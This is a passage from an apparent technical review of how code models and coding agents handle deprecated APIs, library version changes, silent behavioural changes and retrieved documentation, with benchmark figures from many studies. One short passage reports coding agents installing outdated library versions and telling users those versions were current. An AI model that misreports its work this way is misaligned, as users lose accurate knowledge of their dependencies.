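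They then searched public code for functions that called either member of a pair. They found 9,022 functions with the deprecated call and 19,103 with the replacement, cut each one off just before the call, and asked seven models to write the next line. If $D$ is the number of completions with the deprecated call and $R$ the number with its replacement, the deprecated usage rate is

$$\frac{D}{D + R}$$

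The table gives results in percent. "Old code" means functions whose programmers used the deprecated call, and "current code" means functions whose programmers used the replacement.

| Model | Completions that used either call | Deprecated rate, old code | Deprecated rate, current code | Deprecated rate, all |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0 | 77.7 | 9.0 | 24.9 |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8 | 89.6 | 11.3 | 32.6 |
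| CodeGen 6B | 22.7 | 90.0 | 11.1 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0 | 69.7 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3 | 79.4 | 17.0 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4 | 86.9 | 12.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2 | 85.7 | 17.8 | 37.4 |

The surrounding code made far more difference than the choice of model. In both groups, when a model used one of the two calls, it mostly chose the same one as the original programmer. The lines before the gap often contain clues. For instance, one prompt includes a check that PyTorch is at version 1.9.0 or later, the version that deprecated `torch.lstsq`. Some of the agreement may also be memorisation, since the functions came from public projects that could have been in the training data.

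A model working in an old file will therefore probably continue in the old style. That is a mistake if the project has moved to a newer library version, but it may be right if the project has pinned an old one. Wang and colleagues did not give the models a version, so their rate includes both cases.

The overall rates, including the 37.4% for GPT-3.5 that later papers quote, depend on the mix of prompts. The study had about twice as many functions with current calls as with deprecated ones. With equal numbers, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49%. The rates also exclude the 77% to 91% of completions that used neither the current nor the deprecated call.

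Rates also varied by library. They were about 50% to 70% for PyTorch and 30% to 50% for SciPy, but around 20% or less for NumPy, scikit-learn and TensorFlow. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have most trouble when a function moves but is used the same way, because the surrounding code gives no hint about which name to choose. The explanation is plausible, but some libraries contributed very few pairs (three for NumPy and four for SciPy), and their own PyTorch example doesn't fit it. The new function takes its inputs in the opposite order, so `torch.lstsq(B, A)` becomes `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`. If both inputs are square matrices of the same size, a programmer who changes only the name gets the answer to a different problem, with no error.

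Since the deprecated names are known, a program can search a model's output for them. Wang and colleagues built one that deletes everything from the deprecated call onwards, writes the name of the replacement, and has the model finish the line. It fixed more than 85% of the deprecated completions for each of the six open models. Having the model write the inputs again is a sensible precaution, given cases like `lstsq`. But somebody has to keep the program's list of deprecated names and replacements up to date, and the program would break code in a project whose pinned version lacks the replacement.

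### Newer figures for deprecated calls

Models have changed a great deal since GPT-3.5, but newer measurements are scarce. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reused the 145 pairs to test three small models: Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, StarCoder2 3B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. The prompts came from code that used the replacement, and each was completed five times. The models still produced the deprecated call at least once for 76 to 81 of the 145 pairs. This shows that the old calls remain in the models, but not how often a user would see them, because one deprecated completion out of the five was enough to count. All three models' training data ends by February 2024.

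*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) measured how deprecated functions affect test scores, using tasks that a program could solve with either a current or a deprecated function. The researchers scored each answer twice, once accepting both kinds of function (lenient) and once accepting only current ones (strict). Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, scored 30.5% under the lenient rule and 21.9% under the strict one when it wrote code from scratch, and 64.6% and 42.7% when it converted an existing program to a new set of library versions. Of its working answers, about 28% of those written from scratch and 34% of the conversions therefore relied on a deprecated function. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 82 tasks, which would make the first gap seven answers.

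None of these studies covers the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models. In LibEvoBench, the strongest models of early 2026 seldom gave a function name from the wrong version, but this kind of error doesn't include using deprecated functions, which still exist in the required version.

### Old idioms

Sometimes a library or language adds a better way of doing a job and leaves the old one in place, with no deprecation. The Rust function `first_chunk_mut` was a case of this. Go has many more, because the language's developers promise that old programs will keep compiling. These two pieces of code both collect the keys of a map, Go's table of keys and values:

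```go
// works in every version of Go
keys := make([]string, 0, len(m))
for k := range m {
    keys = append(keys, k)
}

// Go 1.23 and later
keys := slices.Collect(maps.Keys(m))
```

According to The Go Blog, the language's developers noticed in December 2024 that coding assistants wrote Go in the style of the bulk of their training data, often even when told to use the latest idioms. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, reported obsolete Go code from every agent it tried, including its own, Junie, and Anthropic's Claude Code. JetBrains was announcing guidelines to correct the problem, so it had an interest in describing it as widespread. In *Why Your Coding Agent Still Writes 2019 Web Code*, Viscomi (2026), who works on Google's Chrome browser, reports that leading agents write hundreds of lines of JavaScript for things that browsers now do by themselves. These are observations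 by people who see a lot of such code, and none gives a rate.

Each case does little harm, and the older form also runs on older versions. Compilers, warnings and tests don't flag it. Only a tool with rules covering both forms can find it, such as the `go fix` command in Go 1.26. The command has "modernizers", each of which recognises one old pattern and rewrites it. *//go:fix inline and the source-level inliner* (Donovan, 2026) describes an addition that lets library developers do the same for their own functions. They rewrite the old function so that it calls the new one and put a special comment above it. The command then replaces calls to the old function throughout a user's program.

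### Silent failures

Python 3.12 introduced a silent failure in `sum()`, the built-in function that adds up a list. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so adding many of them builds up a small error. The new `sum()` keeps track of that error and corrects for it:

```python
payments = [0.1] * 10     # ten payments of 0.1
print(sum(payments))
# Python 3.11 prints 0.9999999999999999
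# Python 3.12 prints 1.0
```

The new answer is better, but a program that compares its totals with ones an earlier version of Python saved will now find a mismatch. Suppose a company wants such a program to go on producing the old totals. Here are four ways of adding up the payments, tried on two lists:

| Code | `[0.25, 0.5, 1.5]` | Ten payments of 0.1 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `sum()` on Python 3.11 (the required result) | 2.25 | 0.9999999999999999 |
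| `sum()` on Python 3.12 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| `math.fsum()`, an exact version of `sum()` | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| A loop that adds one payment at a time | 2.25 | 0.9999999999999999 |

Only the loop is correct. A test with the first list accepts all three versions because a computer can store 0.25, 0.5 and 1.5 exactly, which leaves no rounding error to correct. A test with the second list rejects both wrong versions.

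In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice of input matters. They wrote 73 tasks about documented changes, including the `sum()` change, in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside the browser) and SQLite (a small database program). The change affects the program in 66 tasks, and the other seven are controls. Each task has an old program, a requirement the program must still meet, and an extract from the release notes. In most of the experiments, a repair meant choosing among prepared pieces of code, so there were few enough possible repairs for the researchers to run them all. Hidden tests determined which repairs were right.

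They then measured how many of the wrong repairs would pass a simple check, which ran each repair on ordinary inputs and compared the results with everything the requirement demanded. The check accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs, on average over 52 tasks. In 18 of these tasks it accepted the old program with no repair. After the researchers added one input, written from the release note to trigger the changed behaviour, the check accepted 6.5% of the wrong repairs. It rejected 1% of the correct repairs with or without this input. The share of wrong repairs accepted fell most for silent changes, from 57.1% to 8.0%, but it also fell for changes that raise an error, from 29.7% to 5.3%.

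A weaker check did worse in the same team's earlier study of 33 tasks. It tested only whether the program ran and printed output of the right shape, and it accepted 80% of wrong repairs. A programmer who runs a suggestion once and sees no error is doing roughly the same check.

The 41% depends on which wrong repairs are included. In a set several times larger, 27.8% passed on the ordinary inputs, and 4.5% still passed when the extra input was added. The researchers also added wrong repairs designed to match the old program on ordinary inputs, and of the 297 in the test set, 31 still passed with the extra input. Eighteen of the 31 fail in a part of the affected input range that the extra input did not cover. Another six contain a slightly wrong limit or other constant. For instance, Python now limits how many digits it will convert between text and whole numbers. A repair that allows for this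 but uses a slightly wrong limit can pass a test with one long number and fail on a longer one, so catching it takes several inputs around the limit.

A model can write the extra inputs. GPT-5.6-luna, the low-cost model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, wrote up to three per task from the release note, without seeing the program or the hidden tests. With these inputs, the check accepted 7.0% of wrong repairs. The expected results came from running the old program on the old library version, so they did not depend on the model predicting the right answer. Two weaker models wrote less effective inputs.

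The definition of "wrong" is open to some doubt because the hidden tests usually require the same output as before. An AI reviewer objected to 34 of the 73 test sets, often on the grounds that they were stricter than the stated requirement. Removing the disputed checks changed no verdicts, and three human reviewers, including the first author, rejected every strictness objection in the sample they examined.

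### Repairs that models write from scratch

In another experiment, three models wrote whole repaired programs, each making four attempts at each of the 52 tasks. The percentages accepted are averages over the documented changes. The last two columns cover all 208 attempts by each model, including those that produced no usable program.

| Model | Programs that ran | Of these, wrong | Wrong ones accepted, ordinary inputs | Wrong ones accepted, with extra input | Wrong programs accepted per 100 attempts, ordinary inputs | Wrong programs accepted per 100 attempts, with extra input |
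| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 137 | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 174 | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% | 22.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 199 | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% | 8.2 | 5.8 |

The extra input worked well for the two open models and much less well for GPT-5.6-luna, which made the fewest mistakes, but ones that were harder to catch. With the extra input, GPT-5.6-luna had more undetected wrong programs per attempt than either weaker model, partly because 62 of gpt-oss-20b's answers were not usable programs. The result for GPT-5.6-luna rests on 23 wrong programs from nine documented changes, and the drop from 71.3% to 48.1% could be due to chance. Still, it would make sense for a strong model's remaining mistakes to be subtle, and if the pattern holds for the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models, one well-chosen input will not be enough to catch theirs.

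Each model also supplied its own test cases with the results it expected, but these were poor checks. They rejected 65% of the correct programs from gpt-oss-20b, 49% of those from qwen3.6-35b-a3b and 13% of those from GPT-5.6-luna, because the expected results were wrong. They also passed some wrong programs. The researchers' extra input caught 8 of the 9 from gpt-oss-20b, 5 of the 10 from qwen3.6-35b-a3b and 4 of the 15 from GPT-5.6-luna.

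In all of these tests, the models repaired old programs with the release note supplied. Someone who asks a model for new code gives it neither an old program nor a release note, and doesn't tell it that anything has changed, so the error rates in the table do not show how often ordinary suggestions fail silently. The checking method also cannot be used on new code, because it takes the expected results from the old program.

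The release notes may have mattered less than expected, though. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the prompt, GPT-5.6-luna's first repair was still right in 37 of 45 Python tasks, the same as with the notes. The model was still choosing from prepared pieces of code, but random choices would have been right in only about ten tasks. The Python changes date from 2020 to 2023, so the model had probably learned about them in training.

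### When the model also chooses the version

A model that writes a new program often picks the library versions too, either in a dependency file or in a comment beside each import. It can then pin an old version that suits its outdated code, so running the program doesn't reveal the problem. For example, a model might use `np.alltrue` and pin NumPy 1.24.3. The program runs without a warning because NumPy didn't deprecate the function until version 1.25. The user's new project then starts with a library that is several years old.

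In *Coding Agents Keep Installing the Old Version of Your Library* (November 2026), the developer yahhi tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini on libraries that had changed during the year. For 11 libraries where an agent could install the wrong version, the agents ended on the current one in 32 of 66 runs. The code usually ran fine on the old version, and the agent told the user that this version was current. The exact share doesn't mean much, because one person ran the test, chose libraries that had changed, and did only two runs per agent for each library.

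*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* has the fullest data on which versions models choose. Its test set, PinTrace, contains 1,000 Stack Overflow questions involving 267 Python libraries. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question twice. One prompt asked for a version in a comment beside each import, and the other asked for a separate dependency file.

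Whether the model named a version depended largely on the format. GPT-5.4 named one for 95% of its library uses in comments but only 6% in dependency files. A file without versions makes the installer fetch the newest release, which exposes any mismatch with the model's older code, whereas the comments tended to hide it. The models repeatedly chose the same few releases. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, they chose version 2.31.0 in 75% of cases. About 11% of the versions in comments did not exist. Models often gave 4.8.0 for the image library OpenCV, whose real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

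Old versions also have known security flaws. With versions in comments, 36.7% to 55.7% of answers, depending on the model, included at least one library version with a flaw listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public catalogue. Qwen3 30B had the lowest rate, but it named versions for only 27% of its library uses. Kimi K2.5 had the highest. Of the vulnerable versions, 63% to 75% had a flaw rated high or critical. Between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public before the model's training cutoff, so a lack of recent information isn't the main cause.

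The published rates need careful reading because the researchers used only libraries with at least one catalogued flaw, and a flaw in a library does not always affect the program that uses it. When a model named no version, the researchers also assigned the newest release as of February 2026. This rule almost certainly produced the most common vulnerable choice, Django 6.0.1, which accounts for 400 cases across all ten models. GPT-5.4 is one of those models, yet it never named a release from after its August 2025 cutoff, and Django 6.0.1 came out later than that. The models' own choices therefore account for somewhat less than the published rates.

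Tests don't detect known security flaws in a library. In the researchers' example, a program that pins version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library installs and runs properly, even though that version has seven catalogued flaws. A scanner that compares the dependency file with a vulnerability database will find them. Fixing them can be harder, because for 95% of the vulnerable versions, every other release with the same major number also had a flaw. The user then has to move to a new major version, which is where breaking changes usually occur.

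An old pin can also fail visibly. NumPy 1.24.3 does not install on Python 3.12 because it depends on `distutils`, a module that Python 3.12 removed. Such failures were common. With versions in comments, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs for a second set of tasks installed and passed the type checker on Python 3.10, compared with 34% on Python 3.12. In a separate experiment with programs that had failed to install, the researchers changed only the chosen version, to one up to three releases away. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the repaired programs then passed the type checker, so their code was compatible with a version close to the one the model named.

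Telling a model to avoid versions with known flaws had little effect. The share of GPT-5.4's answers with a vulnerable version fell from 46.2% to 44.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Supplying a suitable version of each library in the prompt worked much better, reducing the share to between 10.9% and 27.6% across the ten models. Some of the remaining cases came from extra libraries that the models added. Supplying versions also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on the second set of tasks from 7.3% to 45.9%. GPT-5.4's pass rate stayed at about 47% to 49%, as the versions it chose itself had usually installed without trouble.

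## Giving the model current documentation in its prompt

Naming a library version in the prompt helps little if the model doesn't know what that version contains. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. In one test of 270 real library changes, giving the model full documentation raised the share of answers that used the changed function and ran without an error from 34% to 58%.

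### From request to prompt

Suppose a project pins pandas 2.0.0, and a programmer asks an assistant to add the rows of one table to the bottom of another. The retrieval system's developers have already downloaded the library's documentation and cut it into passages of a few hundred words. They have also turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The system does the same with the request, picks the three or five passages whose numbers are closest, and puts them in the prompt. If all goes well, the model receives something like this:

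```
Library version: pandas 2.0.0

pandas.concat(objs, *, axis=0, join='outer', ignore_index=False, ...)
    Joins pandas objects along an axis.
    Example: pd.concat([df1, df2], ignore_index=True)

Add the rows of `extra` to the bottom of `sales`.
```

The search may miss the right page because the request never mentions `concat`. The search program that Misra and colleagues used missed about half of the relevant pages.

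The system may also find a page for the wrong version. The old pandas page for `append` describes adding rows to the end of a table, which is almost what the programmer typed, while the page for `concat` describes joining objects along an axis. If the collection mixes versions, a search would probably return the removed function first. The system can avoid this by searching only the pages for the project's version, which it has to read from the dependency file or from a file of project instructions such as AGENTS.md. Letting the model choose the version is riskier, because *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* found that models tend to name old ones.

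The model may not follow the documentation even when the right page is in the prompt. Researchers call a contradiction between the prompt and what a model learned in training a context-memory conflict. A model trained on thousands of programs that use `append` tends strongly to write it, and a few lines about `concat` have to outweigh that tendency. A completely new function causes less conflict, but the model has to learn how to use it from a short text.

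### A test with 270 real changes

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (April 2026) measured how often models follow such instructions. The researchers collected 270 changes from eight Python libraries, all in versions released after December 2023. Of these, 45 were deprecations or removals, 128 were modifications to existing functions and 97 were new functions. SciPy accounted for 118 of the changes. Eleven models with earlier training cutoffs had to write a short usage example for each changed function.

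One prompt contained only a notice of the change, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that `numpy.histogram` does the same job. Another added the function's documentation, with its signature, parameters and usage notes. The adoption rate is the share of answers that used the change at all, even incorrectly. A language model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each answer did so, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 answers. The executable rate is the share of adopting answers that ran without an error on the library version that introduced the change.

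With the notice alone, 74.64% of answers adopted the change and 42.55% of those ran. The second figure leaves out every answer that ignored the notice, so the overall success rate is lower:

$$0.7464 \times 0.4255 \approx 0.32$$

With full documentation, the adoption rate rose to 92.87% and the executable rate to 66.36%. A third prompt instructed the model to reason first and then check its own code for removed functions, missing parameters and invented arguments. This raised the executable rate to 73.9%. The researchers report an 11.33% gain relative to the previous rate, which is about 7.5 percentage points. The self-check contributed about 6 of those points.

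The table shows the share of all answers that both adopted the change and ran, calculated from the published counts. The total for the notice alone is 34% rather than the published 32% because the published averages give the three kinds of change equal weight.

| Kind of change | Notice only | Notice and documentation | With reasoning and self-check |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Deprecated or removed function | 31% | 73% | 78% |
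| Modified function | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All | 34% | 58% | 67% |

Documentation helped most with deprecated functions, where the model only has to switch to a replacement. It often knew the replacement already, since 27 of the 45 cases involved functions from before December 2023. Modified functions were the hardest because they keep their name and change only a parameter or return value, so the usage the model learned and the new instruction apply to the same line of code. GPT-4o mini, the best model overall, succeeded on 94 of the 128 modified functions with the notice alone and on 87 with the documentation as well, a difference that could be due to chance.

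### How the remaining answers failed

With the best prompt, 195 of the 2,970 answers did not adopt the change, and another 781 adopted it but did not run. Of the 195, 42.1% left out the change altogether, 16.4% used only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new. Modified functions accounted for 173 of the 195, and the two smallest models, with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, produced 79 of those.

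When asked to use `unique_values`, a function new in NumPy 2.0, GPT-4o mini wrote the older function and used the new name for the result:

```python
unique_values = np.unique(values)        # what the model did
unique_values = np.unique_values(values) # what the prompt asked for
```

The model's line still works and gives the same values, so the adoption rate counts some acceptable code as a failure. But the task was to demonstrate the new function, and a programmer who had asked for it would have to correct the answer.

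Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of the 781 failures to run, and false assumptions about how the function behaves caused 16%. In one case, GPT-4o mini set an option of SciPy's `cubature` function to `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`. But 47.9% of the failures were unrelated to the change, mostly syntax errors and other ordinary mistakes. That leaves about 600 answers, a fifth of the total, that failed because of the change.

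The study's estimate of how often documentation fails is therefore rather pessimistic. The study tested DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, GPT-4o mini and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, all small or old by the standards of December 2026, and these models would have made syntax errors with unchanged functions too. On the other hand, it counts an answer as a success if it runs, even if the result is wrong. The prompts also named the function and described the change, which a programmer unaware of the change can't do.

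### Signatures, examples and explanations

Liu and colleagues used NovelAPIBench to test the different kinds of information in documentation separately. The benchmark contains only tasks that the model failed three times without documentation. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed 2,145 of the 2,329 candidate tasks this way, and 1,670 of those are in the final set. To pass, a program must run without an error and call the function the same way as the reference solution.

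The researchers split each function's documentation into four parts: the signature with a short note on each parameter, up to three usage examples, an explanation of how the function works, and the source code. They first put the correct function's information in the prompt, and then used a search program to retrieve five passages from the documentation of all candidate functions in the same field. The table gives Pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

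| Information in the prompt | Supplied directly | Found by search |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | 0.8% | not applicable |
| Function name only | 20.4% | 8.1% |
| Explanation | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Signature | 43.0% | 25.6% |
| Source code | 50.0% | 26.1% |
| Examples | 67.2% | 44.8% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% | 49.4% |
| All four | 71.4% | 51.0% |

Examples helped far more than any other single part of the documentation, and a signature with examples was nearly as good as all the parts together. The explanation alone was almost useless because it didn't include the function's name, and only 14% of the answers called the function. Descriptions helped much more in LibEvoBench, probably because the models tested there had already learned most of the names and could recall them from a description.

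Adding the signature to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% on the 294 tasks where an existing function had changed, but by less than a point on tasks with new functions. An example may not use the parameter that changed, whereas the signature lists them all. The same pattern appeared in all six models tested, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The model that wrote the tasks had seen the examples, which gave them an unfair advantage, so Liu and colleagues generated new ones to check the effect. With the new examples alone, the score fell by 6.9 points to 61.0%, still well above the 44.5% with the signature on the same tasks. But for changed functions, the new examples did 8 points worse than the signature, and combining the two helped by 15 points. Documentation for an updated library should therefore include both signatures and examples.

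Other studies also found that code examples help. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), a paper on building data, summarises an earlier experiment with 1,017 functions from less common Python libraries. Accuracy was 66% to 82% with full documentation and 22% to 39% without the code examples. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tested private libraries, which models could not have learned in training. Adding four usage examples improved all 16 measurements. Adding the source code of the required functions to their specifications improved only 4 and made the other 12 worse.

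A list of what changed between two versions may be even more useful for updating old code. *KCoEvo* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds to the prompt a path from the old call to the new one, with steps such as "renamed" or "moved". A program finds the possible steps by comparing library versions. DeepSeek-V3 then converted 96.8% of calls correctly between major versions, up from 59.5%, and 75.0% from a minor to a major version, up from 9.3%. These scores use VersiCode's critical diff check instead of tests, so the real success rates are probably lower. A correct path also comes close to giving the model the answer, which helps a programmer but makes the score a poor measure of the model's own skill.

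### What the search loses

Qwen2.5-Coder scored about 20 points lower when the documentation came from a search than when it was supplied directly (last row of the NovelAPIBench table). The main reason was that the search did not always find the right function. With all four parts in the collection, the five passages included something about the right function in 77% of tasks. The model passed only 1.9% of the other 378 tasks, compared with 60.1% of them when the researchers supplied the documentation. Those tasks account for about 13 of the 20 points.

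The remaining 7 points come from tasks where the search succeeded. The model passed 65.3% of these, compared with 74.7% when it had only the function's complete documentation. A search may return only one passage of a long page, along with passages about functions that the task doesn't need. The search program was also fairly weak, because it read only the first 512 tokens of each passage and 81% of the passages were longer than that. A better search program would recover some of the loss, but retrieval also left about half the tasks unsolved in RustEvo².

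Training can make a model better at using documentation in its prompt. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder on tasks about 80% of the functions and tested it on 348 tasks about the others. When the test prompts contained full documentation, training raised the score from 71.3% to 82.8%. The score reached 85.3% when the training prompts also contained documentation, usually for the right function and two unrelated ones. Training taught the models to read documentation and call the function it describes, whereas the untrained model sometimes wrote its own replacement. It taught them nothing about the functions in the test, and without documentation neither trained model passed more than 2.3% of the tasks. Three knowledge-editing methods, which alter a small part of a model to insert particular facts, gave no significant improvement on these tasks.

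### Old code in the prompt

Assistants also search the project's own files, and an outdated index may contain code that no longer exists. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such code using 17 functions from five Python projects, including Flask and requests. Each function's parameters had changed from one saved version of its project to the next. The models had to write code that called each function. The prompt contained the function's current definition, its old definition, both or neither, with no label showing which was current.

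| Definition in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: correct | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: old-style call | GPT-4.1-mini: correct | GPT-4.1-mini: old-style call |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Current | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Old | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Giving the models old code worked much worse than giving them current code, but it hardly reduced the number of correct answers compared with giving no code, because only one answer was correct with no code. It did change the kind of mistake. Without a definition, the models guessed and wrote calls that fit neither version, whereas with the old definition they wrote plausible calls in the old form. In 22 of 28 cases the error was a missing new argument. For example, one answer passed two arguments to `chop_cells`, a function in the text-formatting library rich that now takes three. A reviewer who remembers the old function could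 easily overlook this error.

When the prompt contained both the old and current definitions, old-style calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1-mini, whichever definition came first. Finding the current code therefore matters more than removing the old code, although about a quarter of the answers still followed the old definition.

The experiment is very small, and Weng and colleagues identified correct and old-style calls by matching text patterns instead of running the code. They included only the 17 functions that Qwen had handled correctly when given the current definition. Adding the two it had failed reduces its rate of old-style calls from 88% to 79%. They also told the models to rely on the retrieved code without revealing its age. In earlier trials, strong models could often ignore misleading passages if the request named the function or version the user wanted. The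 researchers suggest marking each passage with its date or version, which would be an easy precaution, but they did not test it.

### Tests on stronger models

Tests of whether documentation helps newer models are fewer and less careful. Upstash's *Context7 vs Static LLM Knowledge* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, with and without Context7, the company's own service for supplying library documentation. The 50 questions covered libraries and functions that had changed or appeared after the model's training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.8 ran Sonnet's code and compared it with the latest official documentation, and a person reviewed Opus's verdicts.

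Code from 13 of the 50 answers failed to run when the model had no documentation, compared with 1 when it did. The number of answers that fully followed the current recommendations rose from 0 to 42 with documentation. The outdated answers contained 72 uses of older functions or patterns that still work and only 2 of removed ones, so most of these uses would not have stopped a program from running. On little-known libraries, the model usually said that it didn't know enough to answer. Combining several libraries was the hardest task, with 6 of 10 projects failing to run when the model had no documentation and 1 of 10 when it did.

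Upstash sells the service and acknowledges that it chose questions the model was likely to get wrong, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much the service helps in everyday programming. The test also used only the latest documentation, so it did not measure how well the approach works for projects pinned to an old version. Context-memory conflict still occurs in stronger models. One answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged receiving the correct current documentation but still used the old pattern.

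In October 2026, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, tested GPT-5 and four other models on frameworks for building applications around language models. These frameworks change quickly. In their opening example, GPT-5.2 wrote three import lines that the current version of one of them, LangChain, does not accept. One asked for a real class from its former location:

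```python
from langchain.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader            # GPT-5.2
from langchain_community.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader  # current
```

The researchers examined 100 programs by hand, written by models including Mistral and DeepSeek, and found at least one import problem in 84 of them. In 93 of the 228 problems, the program imported a real class or function from the wrong place, and in 28 it imported something that does not exist. A documentation page that shows the correct import line would fix most of the imports from the wrong place.

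Majdoub and colleagues' system asks a model which libraries a task needs, searches the web for the official documentation, and keeps the import lines and short code examples. After the model writes the program, the system checks that it compiles and that its packages install, and another step compares it with the documentation and sends back corrections. Across 300 tasks, this reduced GPT-5's library-related errors by 38.1%, and those of the other models by 41.8% to 54.6%. GPT-5's rate of correct programs rose by only 4%, but "correct" here means little more than that the program compiles, which is a weak test in Python. The study compared the whole system with a plain prompt, so the main figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the documentation rather than the checks.

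## Coding agents that can look up documentation and run code

Coding agents should be able to correct outdated knowledge by opening a project's files, reading the installed copy of a library and running the code they have written, but they often don't check. In January 2026, Vercel, the company that develops the web framework Next.js, gave an agent a package of current documentation to open when needed. The agent didn't open it in 56% of cases and solved 10 of 19 tasks, the same number as without the package. When Vercel instead listed the documentation pages in a file that the agent always reads, the agent solved all 19.

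### The loop and its weak point

Suppose an agent has to add rows to a table in a project that pins pandas 2.0.0, and its model remembers the removed `append` function. A careful agent would go through these steps:

1. Read the dependency file and find `pandas==2.0.0`.
2. Look up what that version offers, in its documentation or in the installed package.
3. Write the code.
4. Run it, along with the project's tests.
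5. Read any error message.
6. Revise the code and run it again.

The lookup takes a few short commands, shown here with their results as comments:

```
pip show pandas
# Version: 2.0.0
python -c "import pandas as pd; print(hasattr(pd.DataFrame, 'append'))"
# False
python -c "import pandas as pd; help(pd.concat)"
# the signature, the parameters and some examples
```

The installed package is a better source than a website because it is always the version the project runs. But agents tend to skip the lookup. A model trained on thousands of programs that use `append` has no reason to check whether it has been removed, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used the search tool it had in LibEvoBench.

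If an agent skips the documentation, running the code can still reveal an outdated call. Under pandas 2.0, calling `append` on a DataFrame raises an `AttributeError`, and the model can then switch to `concat`. The error message can also mislead, because recent versions of Python add the hint `Did you mean: '_append'?`, which points to a private method. Old idioms and silent failures produce no error, so the agent finishes the job and treats the code as correct.

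### Skills and AGENTS.md files

Developers have two common ways to give an agent current information. AGENTS.md is a text file in a project's main folder that agent programs add to the prompt in every session. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, more than 60,000 open-source projects have one. Claude Code uses a file called CLAUDE.md for the same purpose. A skill is a folder of instructions and documents that the agent opens only if it decides to. Until then, the prompt contains just the skill's name and a short description.

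A skill uses less context than a long AGENTS.md file, which takes up space in every request, including those unrelated to the library. But the agent has to identify when it needs the skill.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares the two methods on tasks built around Next.js 16, whose newest functions were not in models' training data. A project had to build, satisfy a linter (a program that checks code against a set of rules) and pass its tests.

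| Setup | Built | Passed the linter | Passed the tests | Passed overall |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill available | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vercel doesn't name the model or say how many tasks it used. There were almost certainly 19, because Next.js' *feat(next-codemod): add agents-md command for AI coding agents* lists 19 tasks and every percentage in the table is a whole number of tasks out of 19. Nine of the task names refer to recent additions such as `forbidden` and `updateTag`. The other ten cover older practices, such as using the Next.js image component. Without documentation, the agent solved ten tasks. It may well have failed on exactly the nine recent additions, but Vercel does not list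 the failures.

With so few tasks, the ranking of the remedies is uncertain. The agent solved four more tasks with the index than with the skill and an instruction. If the two were equally good, four differences would all favor the same option by chance one time in eight. The agent solved nine more tasks with the index than with no documentation, and nine differences would all favor the same option by chance only one time in 256.

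The wording of the instruction to use the skill also affected how well it worked. When Vercel told the agent that it must open the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In a task on the new caching feature, it wrote the page correctly but left out a required change to the project's configuration file. It made both changes when told to explore the project first and then open the skill.

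### Why an index was not enough

The index in AGENTS.md is only 8 kilobytes. It lists the names of the documentation files for the project's version of Next.js, with an instruction to rely on those files over what the model learned in training. Vercel thinks this worked because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look something up. That is only partly right, because the agent still has to open the correct file.

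A follow-up test a few days later made the weakness clear. Next.js 16 had renamed `middleware.ts`, the file for code that runs on every request to a website, to `proxy.ts`. The developers wrote a task that never mentioned either name and just asked the agent to log every request to the console. Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval* reports the pass rate under three instructions:

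| Instruction in AGENTS.md | Pass rate |
| :--- | :--- |
| Prefer the documentation to training | 0% |
| The agent must read the documentation | about 20% to 40% |
| What the agent remembers about Next.js is wrong for this project | 100% (6 of 6 runs) |

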